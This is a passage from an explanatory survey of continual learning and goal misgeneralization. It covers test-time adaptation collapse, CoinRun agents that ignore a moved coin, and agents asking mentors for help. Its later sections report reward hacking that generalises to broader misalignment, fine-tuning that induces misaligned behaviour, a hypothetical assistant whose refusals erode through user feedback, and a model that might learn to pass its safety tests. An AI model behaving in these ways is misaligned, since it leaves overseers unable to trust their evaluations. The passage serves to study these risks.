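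Dense fog lowers the scores by 2.5, to −0.5 and −4.5, so the robot now classifies every stretch as clear. The average push is (−0.118 − 0.049)/2 = −0.083. Each step therefore lowers the scores further and makes the robot more confident in the same wrong answer. A network that gives the same answer to every image with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, which is the best possible value on this measure.

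Even on a clear day, the robot gradually stops recognising obstacles if only one stretch in 20 is blocked, as at the harbour. The many negative scores outweigh the few positive ones, so the average push is −0.19. Real networks have more than one adjustable number, but the example shows that entropy minimisation relies on most predictions already being right and on the answers being reasonably balanced.

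In 2023 Ori Press and colleagues tested such methods on very long streams of photographs whose noise, blur and other distortions changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods they tested eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. They then tried a simple alternative, RDumb, which adapts in a similar way but returns to its original weights every 1,000 steps. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods. Because a reset also discards anything useful the network has learned, this result suggests that accumulated errors hurt the other methods more than accumulated knowledge helped them.

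More recent work has tried to keep more of that knowledge. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) hides increasing amounts of each image and requires the network to be less certain when more is hidden, which makes it harder for the network to settle on the same confident answer for every image. RDumb++ (2026) resets when measures of drift suggest that adaptation has become harmful, and its reported accuracy was about three percentage points higher than RDumb's on streams of a million images. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also uses the risk of collapse to decide when to reset, and it restores only part of the network. These methods improve on a fixed reset schedule but still rely on resets or another barrier against collapse.

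Test-time adaptation can help in an unfamiliar district from the first batch of images, before any labels are available. It cannot detect that the council has closed the green lanes, because the entropy of a confident prediction is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can adapt by changing the model's weights or by changing the text and software around it. Putting lessons in the model's context does not change the weights, so it cannot cause catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense. But the context has limited room, and the model may not use its contents well.

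*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model had to follow several rules in its instructions while another language model tried over three turns to make it break one, adjusting its messages after each attempt. A program checked the replies against the rules. The stream contained 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

The system stores each conversation and its result in a replay buffer and repeatedly trains a small set of added weights on random samples from that buffer. Earlier versions of the model produced the old conversations, so the system adjusts for how much more or less likely the current version would be to produce each one. It discards conversations after a set number of updates, so replay mainly helps it learn more from each conversation rather than keep a permanent record of old tasks.

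They tried three training algorithms. The best, SDPO, gave the checker's written feedback to a slowly changing copy of the model, then trained the model to match that copy's predictions without receiving the feedback. The alternative without weight updates kept up to 20,000 tokens of feedback from past scenarios in the context, dropping the oldest first. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the model resisted.

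| Method | Groups not yet seen | Forgetting | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2 |
| Feedback in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The model had trained on every group by the end, so the 61.2 per cent on groups it had not yet seen is better evidence of how it handles new situations, although even those groups came from the same category of one benchmark. The age limit on replay also had a large effect. REINFORCE++ improved from 31.2 to 43.9 per cent as the limit rose from 1 update to 25, then collapsed at 50, where SDPO was still improving.

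Fallah and colleagues tested one model and tuned the settings by hand. They measured forgetting only on earlier attack scenarios, so the results don't show whether the updates weakened other abilities or the model's safety training. The comparison also used a basic form of context, a log of past feedback that the model hadn't been trained to use.

Training can make context much more useful. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to write notes for themselves between tasks. The reward for each note depends mainly on how well the model performs on later tasks in the same environment. In one game, the agent crosses a frozen lake using buttons A to D, without knowing which direction each button moves it. The directions stay fixed within an environment but change between environments.

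After this training, Qwen3-8B's success rate on the first task in a new environment rose from about 18 to 45 per cent. On the fourth task it rose from 28 to 76 per cent, because the agent could by then have recorded what the buttons did. The model's weights did not change between those four tasks. Like MAML, the approach prepares a model to adapt to unfamiliar environments and assumes that the same kind of learning will work in them. If the buttons changed halfway through, the agent would rely on outdated notes until it revised them.

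An agent can also revise its prompts, tools and stored skills, together called its harness. In *Adaptive Auto-Harness*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used an unchanged Claude Sonnet 4.6 to solve tasks while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 updated Sonnet's harness from past results. The full system made a correct trade in 80.9 per cent of prediction markets, against 22.2 per cent with a fixed harness, and solved 50.2 per cent of security challenges, against 37.2 per cent.

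Most of the updated agent's gain on the markets came from trading more often. The fixed agent traded in only 31.5 per cent of them, and every market it skipped counted as a failure. When it did trade, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, against 82.6 per cent for the updated agent. From a $5,000 stake, the fixed agent made a simulated profit of $403 and the updated agent made $881, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The updated agent chose better trades, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

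The stored instructions grew in all 16 runs, but four of the updated agents did worse overall than the fixed agent. One agent went from 19.6 points ahead of the fixed agent to 20.7 points behind while its instructions more than doubled in length. By then it had almost stopped trading, and its answering rate had fallen from 47.2 to 3.5 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also froze harnesses partway through two streams and compared them with versions that continued to update. They used energy distance, which is zero only if two distributions are the same, to measure how far later tasks had shifted from those before the freeze. Frozen harnesses tended to fall further behind when the shift was larger, with a correlation of −0.53. In a linear relation, shift would account for about 28 per cent of the variation in how far they fell behind.

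The correlation does not show that the shift caused the loss. Tasks further from the freeze may differ more, but the updated harness has also had more time to improve, so it could pull ahead even in a stable stream. Comparing results at equal times after the freeze, with different amounts of shift, would separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues recorded only one history for each system, did not equalise the computation spent on updates, and could not rule out that some answers had leaked into the market records.

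### Cursor Tab and Lyft

Few companies have described systems that learn continually from live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described one in a September 2025 post on its blog. The system is its autocomplete model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains Tab with reinforcement learning, based on whether users accept its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

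In the example in Cursor's post, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit to users was seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

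Lyft, a ride-hailing company, uses reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) describes a system that estimates drivers' future earnings and updates those estimates in real time. A match that takes a driver to a busy area can then be worth more than its fare. Lyft tested the system by switching repeatedly between the old and new algorithms in the same markets. In 2021 it adopted the system everywhere it operated, and it reported more than $30 million a year in additional revenue.

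Cursor and Lyft reported these figures themselves. The figures show that systems can learn from live use at a large scale, but not how much the constant updates contributed. Cursor compared its new model with the previous one, and Lyft compared its new algorithm with the old one. Neither reported a comparison with a version that had the same design and early training but stopped learning.

The two companies also have unusually good feedback. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds, and a completed ride has a known price. But acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, because a programmer may accept code with a hidden bug. Tab also can't learn whether users would have liked the suggestions it withheld, just as the robot can't learn about the stretches it avoids.

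### Continual updates or scheduled retraining

Retraining is also a way to adapt to new districts, so the makers have to decide whether a method that works between retraining runs is worth the extra effort. These methods differ in what they need from an unfamiliar district before they can help there.

| Method | What it needs from the new district |
|---|---|
| Consolidation or Bayesian gradient descent | Labelled data for ordinary training; the method itself protects old knowledge |
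| New expert | Enough labelled data to train it |
| AMSC | Rewards, and a related task in its library |
| Continual-MAML | A small labelled batch |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled inputs that the model mostly gets right |
| Notes or an updated harness | Results from earlier attempts |
| Scheduled retraining | Labelled data, and time until the next run |

Continual updating takes less computation than retraining from scratch. Suppose each month brings the same amount of data and training makes one pass over it. After 24 months, retraining from scratch every month has processed 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 months' worth of data. A learner that trains on each new month's data and an equal amount of replay has processed about 48, roughly a sixth as much. The saving can be smaller in practice, as in the TiC-LM experiments, where it was a factor of 2.6.

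How much accuracy a robot gains by learning during deliveries depends on how fast the city changes. If 5 per cent of deliveries move to new contexts each year, a robot retrained monthly loses only about 0.4 per cent of its coverage between retrainings. Learning during deliveries could recover at most that much. Demand for rides can change within an hour, so monthly retraining would be useless for Lyft's estimates.

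Fast updates also need fast and reliable feedback. If inspectors take two weeks to label the robot's images, hourly updates would mostly reuse old data or train the robot on its own predictions. Scheduled retraining gives the makers time to correct labels, remove bad data and add data from contexts that the robot's recent rounds missed.

The strongest argument for a schedule is that people can test a fixed version before they release it. Suppose developers accept any update that passes a test, and a useless update has a one in ten chance of passing, the level SHIFT-JEV uses. They would accept about one useless update a year with monthly retraining, but two or three a day with hourly updates. Testing each hourly version on 80 fresh items would also take 1,920 labelled items a day, and reusing the same items would gradually select for versions that do well only on those items.

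An average score can also hide harm to one group of patients. Caccia and colleagues warn that a diagnostic system that learns from new patients could get worse at diagnosing an earlier group, because their framework allows the system to forget some tasks faster than others. With scheduled releases, a hospital can test each new version on every group before using it on patients. A system that changes with each case needs continuous monitoring and a way to return to an earlier version.

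A system can adapt while its developers keep the ability to check or undo changes. Cursor's updates are frequent, but each is a separate version that the company could test or withdraw. Test-time adaptation with resets repeatedly returns the model to a version that somebody has checked. For the delivery robot, the makers could retrain the vision network every month and keep the council's lane rules in a separate table, which they update the same day a rule changes. They could then check a rule change by reading one line, without finding out what else had changed in the network.

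## Goals and safety tests outside the training tasks

In an unfamiliar district, the robot may lose a skill, for instance by getting stuck on cobbles it has never crossed. It may also keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. If every customer during training lived at the far end of a street, the robot might learn to drive to the end of the street, whoever the parcel is for. Where customers live halfway along, it would still avoid every obstacle but drive past the right door.

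Driving past the door is a case of goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. They argue that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

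The distinction is harder to draw for systems that only classify. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Such a network may have become worse at recognising pneumonia, or it may always have detected something that accompanied pneumonia only at the first hospital. Langosco and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because it let them separate an agent's information about its surroundings from the goal it seems to pursue.

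### CoinRun with the coin moved

Researchers trained agents on CoinRun, the game Cobbe and colleagues had used to measure how many training levels an agent needs to generalize to new ones. The agent starts on the left, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still jumped over gaps and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the wall.

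An agent heading for the wall sometimes hits the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

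Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level could find coins anywhere in the level.

Other games needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where a mouse had always found cheese in the top right corner. They placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The number of levels matters less here than what varies between them. Armstrong and colleagues' 100,000 levels differed in walls, gaps and monsters, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

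### Why the reward could not separate the two goals

The intended reward is for getting the coin. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so a reward for reaching that end would be equal to the intended one. A policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the wall at that end both score 10, so the reward doesn't favour either policy.

Suppose a fraction ε of training levels have a moved coin, and the wall-seeking policy hits it by accident with probability a. On average, that policy earns 10ε(1 − a) fewer points per level than a coin-seeking policy. If ε is 0.02 and a is 0.5, the difference is 0.1 points out of 10. This difference is small, but it always favours the coin-seeking policy, and over millions of training steps it can be enough for the agent to learn to seek the coin.

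When the training reward is consistent with more than one goal, the agent tends to learn whichever is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn a substitute goal when that goal relies on simpler features or earns reward more often than the intended one. The goal "move right", for example, doesn't require recognising a coin. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although the training reward was as consistent with choosing by shape as by colour.

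The substitute goal need not match the intended one perfectly. In one game, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

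None of these failures came from a badly written reward, which lets an agent score well while behaving in ways nobody wanted. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, and the agent scored poorly on it once the coin had moved.

### Whether the agent has a goal at all

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that several goals could explain why an agent runs to the right, such as "move right" and "reach a tall wall". To tell these two apart, they built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and continued through it every time, which fits "move right".

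The training algorithm, PPO, produces both a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Because the policy behaved as if it valued moving right and the critic as if it valued the wall, describing the agent as having one true goal is misleading.

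The formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of a sequence of actions. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward from a list of candidates, and the second is that it follows a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the test reward is low and the first explanation fits better. This definition avoids claims about the agent's inner motives.

In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99 per cent probability of goal-directedness to an agent that walked to the goal's old position, and 6.7 per cent to one that got stuck when it started from a new square. Both agents failed, but only the first acted as if it were pursuing a goal. The method requires a list of candidate rewards, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

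Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers to start from behaviour. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, he argues that nobody can observe an agent's true internal goal, which may not even be a coherent concept, but people can test whether good behaviour in one situation carries over to another. He still finds talk of goals useful, because trying to be safe and failing differs from not trying. The behavioural question is enough to design a test for the delivery robot. A tester can put the customer halfway along the street and see where the robot stops.

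### Offering a choice of goals

If the training data fit two goals, a system could work out both and get feedback on which is right. Armstrong and colleagues took this approach with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels without reward, each with the coin in a new place, and stored images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin.

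| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose between two images | 71.7% |

The person's choice supplied one bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. Performance improved, but the best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. The comparison also favours ACE, because the standard agent did not train on the new levels. A fairer control would have trained on them for the same number of steps, with a reward for moving right.

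ACE is a proprietary algorithm, and Armstrong and colleagues tested it on one game. Its success also required the right goal to be among the candidates, because a person shown two wrong images can't correct the agent by choosing one. Even so, the experiment suggests that people could resolve some ambiguities with little effort. For example, the robot's makers could choose in seconds between a picture of the robot at the end of the street and one of it at the customer's door.

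### Asking for help

Plaut proposes that agents recognise unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously, by asking for help or falling back on a safe action. He considers three alternatives and finds each insufficient. One is training on everything, which is impossible in a general environment that keeps changing. Another is constant human supervision, which becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and people may react too slowly.

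The remaining alternative is to train a system that always generalises correctly, but some situations are ambiguous no matter how intelligent the system is. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase in the way. Its training does not determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it needs more information.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this idea in CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin at the end of each level could ask a mentor for its next action. The mentor was a second agent, trained with coins in random places. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods when they asked for help on the same share of time steps.

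Five methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as by asking for help when the highest action probability fell below a threshold. Two others applied the anomaly detector Deep-SVDD to either the raw image or the agent's internal features. To find out how much better asking could be, Trinh and colleagues also trained two helpers directly on the test levels, which would be impossible in real use.

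| What triggered a request | When the agent usually asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next action | At the right-hand wall | Worse than asking at random |
| Anomaly in the agent's features | Throughout the level | About as good as asking at random |
| Helper trained on test levels, raw image | When the coin was in view | Far better than asking at random |
| Helper trained on test levels, agent's features | Near ledges | Far better than asking at random |

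Every method improved on never asking, but the action-based ones asked too late. An agent that has learned to move right is as sure of its next step beside a misplaced coin as it was in training. It becomes uncertain only at the wall, where the level doesn't end as it did in training. The agent's confidence reflects whether it knows how to pursue its goal, and is little evidence of whether the goal is right. The same weakness would affect the robot passing the customer's door, because it would know how to continue down the street.

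The two specially trained helpers show why the agent's features were of little use. The helper that saw the raw image called the mentor in 11.4 per cent of time steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's features called the mentor more often without the coin (13.4 per cent) than with it (6.1 per cent), and seems to have learned that ledges are good places for a mentor to take over. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features hardly represent the coin. Training did not require the agent to distinguish a coin from the wall beside it, and a detector that relies on the agent's features cannot use information that the network has discarded.

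A 2026 follow-up by Pavel Czempin and others, which Plaut describes, changed the rules so that the mentor took over for the rest of the level after one request. Average returns were roughly 8 to 10 out of 10, which left little room for improvement. Two simple methods did best, one that asked when the highest action probability was low and one that asked at each step with a fixed probability. More elaborate detectors did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask.

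The new rules may explain why action uncertainty did better than before. An agent stuck at the wall no longer uses up its allowance with repeated requests, and the mentor can still go back for the coin. Asking at a fixed rate also works because failed attempts last longer. With a 1 per cent chance of asking at each step, an agent that succeeds in 50 steps has a 39 per cent chance of asking at least once, compared with 99 per cent for one that wanders for 500 steps. Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. A late request would be useless if the wall killed the agent.

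### When a mistake is permanent

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try everything and recover from their errors. This approach fails when an error can't be undone, as in Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent chooses once between two actions, with no way to know in advance which is better. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to 0 forever. If the agent picks wrongly with probability p, its expected loss over T steps is pT, and no later learning can reduce it.

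A mentor can supply the missing information. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some errors are permanent and nobody resets the environment. Both the number of requests and the regret (the expected reward lost compared with the mentor) grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. If the number of requests were the square root of T, there would be 100 in the first 10,000 steps (1 per cent) and 1,000 in the first million (0.1 per cent). For the guarantee to hold in the Heaven or Hell problem, p must approach zero as T grows, because a fixed p would make regret grow in proportion to T.

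The proof assumes local generalisation, meaning that what the agent learns in one state transfers to similar states, but less reliably as the similarity falls. The agent must also choose among policies simple enough to learn from a stream of data, and the algorithm must compute similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In CoinRun, for example, a level with a moved coin looks much like a training level but calls for different behaviour. A suitable measure of similarity would have to give the coin's position great weight, which the agents' features did not. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a mentor who makes permanent mistakes would set a poor standard.

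In 2026, Sarah Liaw and Plaut studied an agent that has no mentor. At each step it either follows its trained policy or abstains, which earns 0 and gives it no information. They assume that the policy earns a positive reward in a fully familiar state, that states are drawn independently from one distribution, and that reward changes only gradually with distance from familiar states. Suppose the reward in a familiar state is 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At a distance of 0.6, the policy's reward could be as low as −0.2, so trying it risks little. At a distance of 5, the reward could be as low as −9.

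Their algorithm therefore experiments near familiar states, stops using the policy wherever it has enough evidence of losses, and abstains in states far from familiar ones. It explores a larger region when it has more time to benefit. Its regret, now measured against the best possible choices, again grows more slowly than T. But a delivery robot rarely meets states independently, since each image resembles the last. Some dangers also begin abruptly, so a safe position half a metre from the edge of a quay is close to positions where the robot would fall.

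Plaut accepts that a badly misaligned agent would probably not ask for help, and presents asking as part of training a cooperative agent, not as a way to catch a hostile one. An agent that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to ask, because it can learn more about what to do from the answer.

### Caution in language models

The CoinRun experiments used small networks and one kind of game. Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models. One obstacle is that developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell which situations are unfamiliar to a model. Researchers have studied a related problem, reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it. In 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues reported that models trained to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks also showed misaligned behaviour elsewhere. This is evidence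 of unwanted generalisation, but unlike the CoinRun training, this training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

There is more evidence on whether language models can recognise when to be cautious. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models tuned for conversation, the probability a model gave its chosen answer was a poor estimate of how often such answers were right. But correct answers still tended to get higher probabilities, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. For example, a model that gives 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate the two. SHIFT-JEV's abstention rule relies on thresholds of this kind.

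In 2025, Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and others tested a simpler form of caution in agents that use software tools. They gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks and added one of two instructions to the prompt. The short instruction allowed the model to quit at any time. The detailed one required it to quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

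| Instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Model may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Model must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Safety rose by 0.64 on average for the proprietary models. The results suggest that the models could already identify many risky situations but needed permission, or an order, to quit. However, the study did not test a prompt that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement. The tasks also contained recognisable risks. A model that confidently pursued a wrong goal might not quit, just as the CoinRun agents did not ask for help.

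### How learning after release dates a safety test

So far the agent has stayed fixed while its surroundings changed, but a system that learns in use can also move away from the version that was tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post by Fazl Barez for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. The evaluation stays informative because the deployed model is the one that evaluators tested. If each conversation changes the weights, users interact with later models that nobody has tested.

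Refusing a harmful request depends on the same weights as every other skill, so the forgetting described earlier can affect it too. Barez imagines a coding assistant that learns from whether its users are satisfied. Users with legitimate security jobs object to its refusals, and over thousands of conversations it learns to refuse less often, even though nobody attacks it and no single update has much effect. The case is hypothetical, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it would be.

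*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) extends the concern to systems with fixed weights. A system's answer to a question also depends on everything it carries forward, including stored notes and earlier conversation, so the same question can get a different answer next month or for a different user. Barez distinguishes stored text from weight updates, because a developer can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Both positions are reasonable, since stored text can make a test out of date just as a weight update can, but it is much easier to inspect and reverse.

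Methods for making models safe face a similar problem. According to the 2025 conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many of them assume a single, unchanging base model.

### What fine-tuning shows

The best evidence that further learning can disturb behaviours it did not target comes from fine-tuning, in which developers deliberately train a finished model on additional data. Pacchiardi and colleagues collect several cases. In 2025, Jan Betley and others found that fine-tuning a model on narrow misaligned behaviour made it misaligned in much broader contexts. In another case, rewarding a "Nerdy" style of conversation made a model mention goblins more often.

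Small reinforcement learning experiments show the same effect on explicit safety rules. *SafeAdapt* (2026) trained agents on one grid world and then adapted them to another. In Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross ice without falling into holes, ordinary further training and elastic weight consolidation both produced unsafe paths in the original task. The SafeAdapt method restricts updates so that the agent stays safe in every safety-critical state of the original task, and it produced no unsafe paths there. All three methods performed optimally on the new task, so reward on that task did not show which agents had become unsafe in the original one.

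Safety violations can also be concentrated at task boundaries. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), they rose at the start of each task for every method tested, although the safety rules never changed. A method that built the safety rules into its protection of old knowledge had consistently fewer violations than one that only protected old knowledge. Testing only at the end of each task could miss the period with the most violations, just as it can miss the stability gap.

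These results establish that updates can weaken safe behaviour, but not how fast this would happen in a widely used model that learned from its users. Fine-tuning is a single, deliberate step on chosen data, and the data in some of these experiments was likely to cause trouble. Learning from users might weaken safe behaviour less, because most conversations are harmless, or more, because small changes accumulate and attackers can supply some of the data.

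Claims about stronger continual learners are still forecasts. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that released models do not typically learn from their users. Barez expected it to be some time before the most advanced models learn continually at scale. Narrower systems such as Cursor's Tab already update several times a day, and chatbots with memory carry information between conversations.

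### Repeated tests

Developers can repeat safety tests after each update. This is practical for one system with well-defined tasks, but a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user may have millions of versions. Developers also have to compare each version with the released one, because a comparison with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests at release and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 points. If each test uses 1,000 fresh requests, chance alone moves the result by about 0.3 points, which hides the effect of a single update. After 50 updates the rate is 94 per cent, and a comparison with the released version would easily reveal the decline.

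Barez suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, re-evaluating it automatically if it exceeds those limits, and logging what it has learned. He also warns that a model that learns from its tests might learn to pass them. Pausing learning during each test would prevent this. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running a system through long simulated histories before release, pausing its learning at intervals to test it, and using the results to train monitors that predict how a deployed copy will change.

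Such predictions could fail for two reasons. First, small differences between histories might grow rapidly. A difference that doubled every five updates would be about a thousand times larger after 50. Second, rare histories might lead to lasting bad behaviour, and the simulations might not include any of them. No number of simulated histories with good outcomes can rule this out. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the severity of both problems as an open empirical question. They suggest designs that limit how much a system learns before it is checked, and that pause or reverse learning when its behaviour becomes hard to predict.

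### Inspecting what a system has stored

When an agent keeps its lessons as text, people can also inspect them directly. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis score edits to an agent's skill files, which contain instructions for its work. They convert the text before and after each edit into vectors and use labelled examples to learn which direction of change corresponds to a behavioural trait. A new edit's score is how far it moves the text in that direction. They tested the method on one trait, with only 68 labelled pairs. Because the score measures the text and not the agent's behaviour, it could miss a harmless-looking edit that changes behaviour in an unexpected way.

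*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) measures how a memory entry affects an agent's behaviour. Its procedure freezes the agent's memory partway through a stream of tasks, then compares results on later tasks with and without that entry, repeating each comparison five times. In one stream, the structure of a database changes after task 20, the memory is frozen after task 30, and tasks 31 to 40 serve as the test. The comparison can therefore show that an entry that was correct before the change is harmful after it.

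The robot's makers could delete the note "green lanes are open to robots" and check whether deliveries improve. Testing each of 20 notes this way, on 10 deliveries repeated five times, would take 1,000 deliveries with a note missing, so they would want a simulator. The procedure can also miss a harmful note that has a duplicate. If two notes both describe the green lanes as open, removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless.
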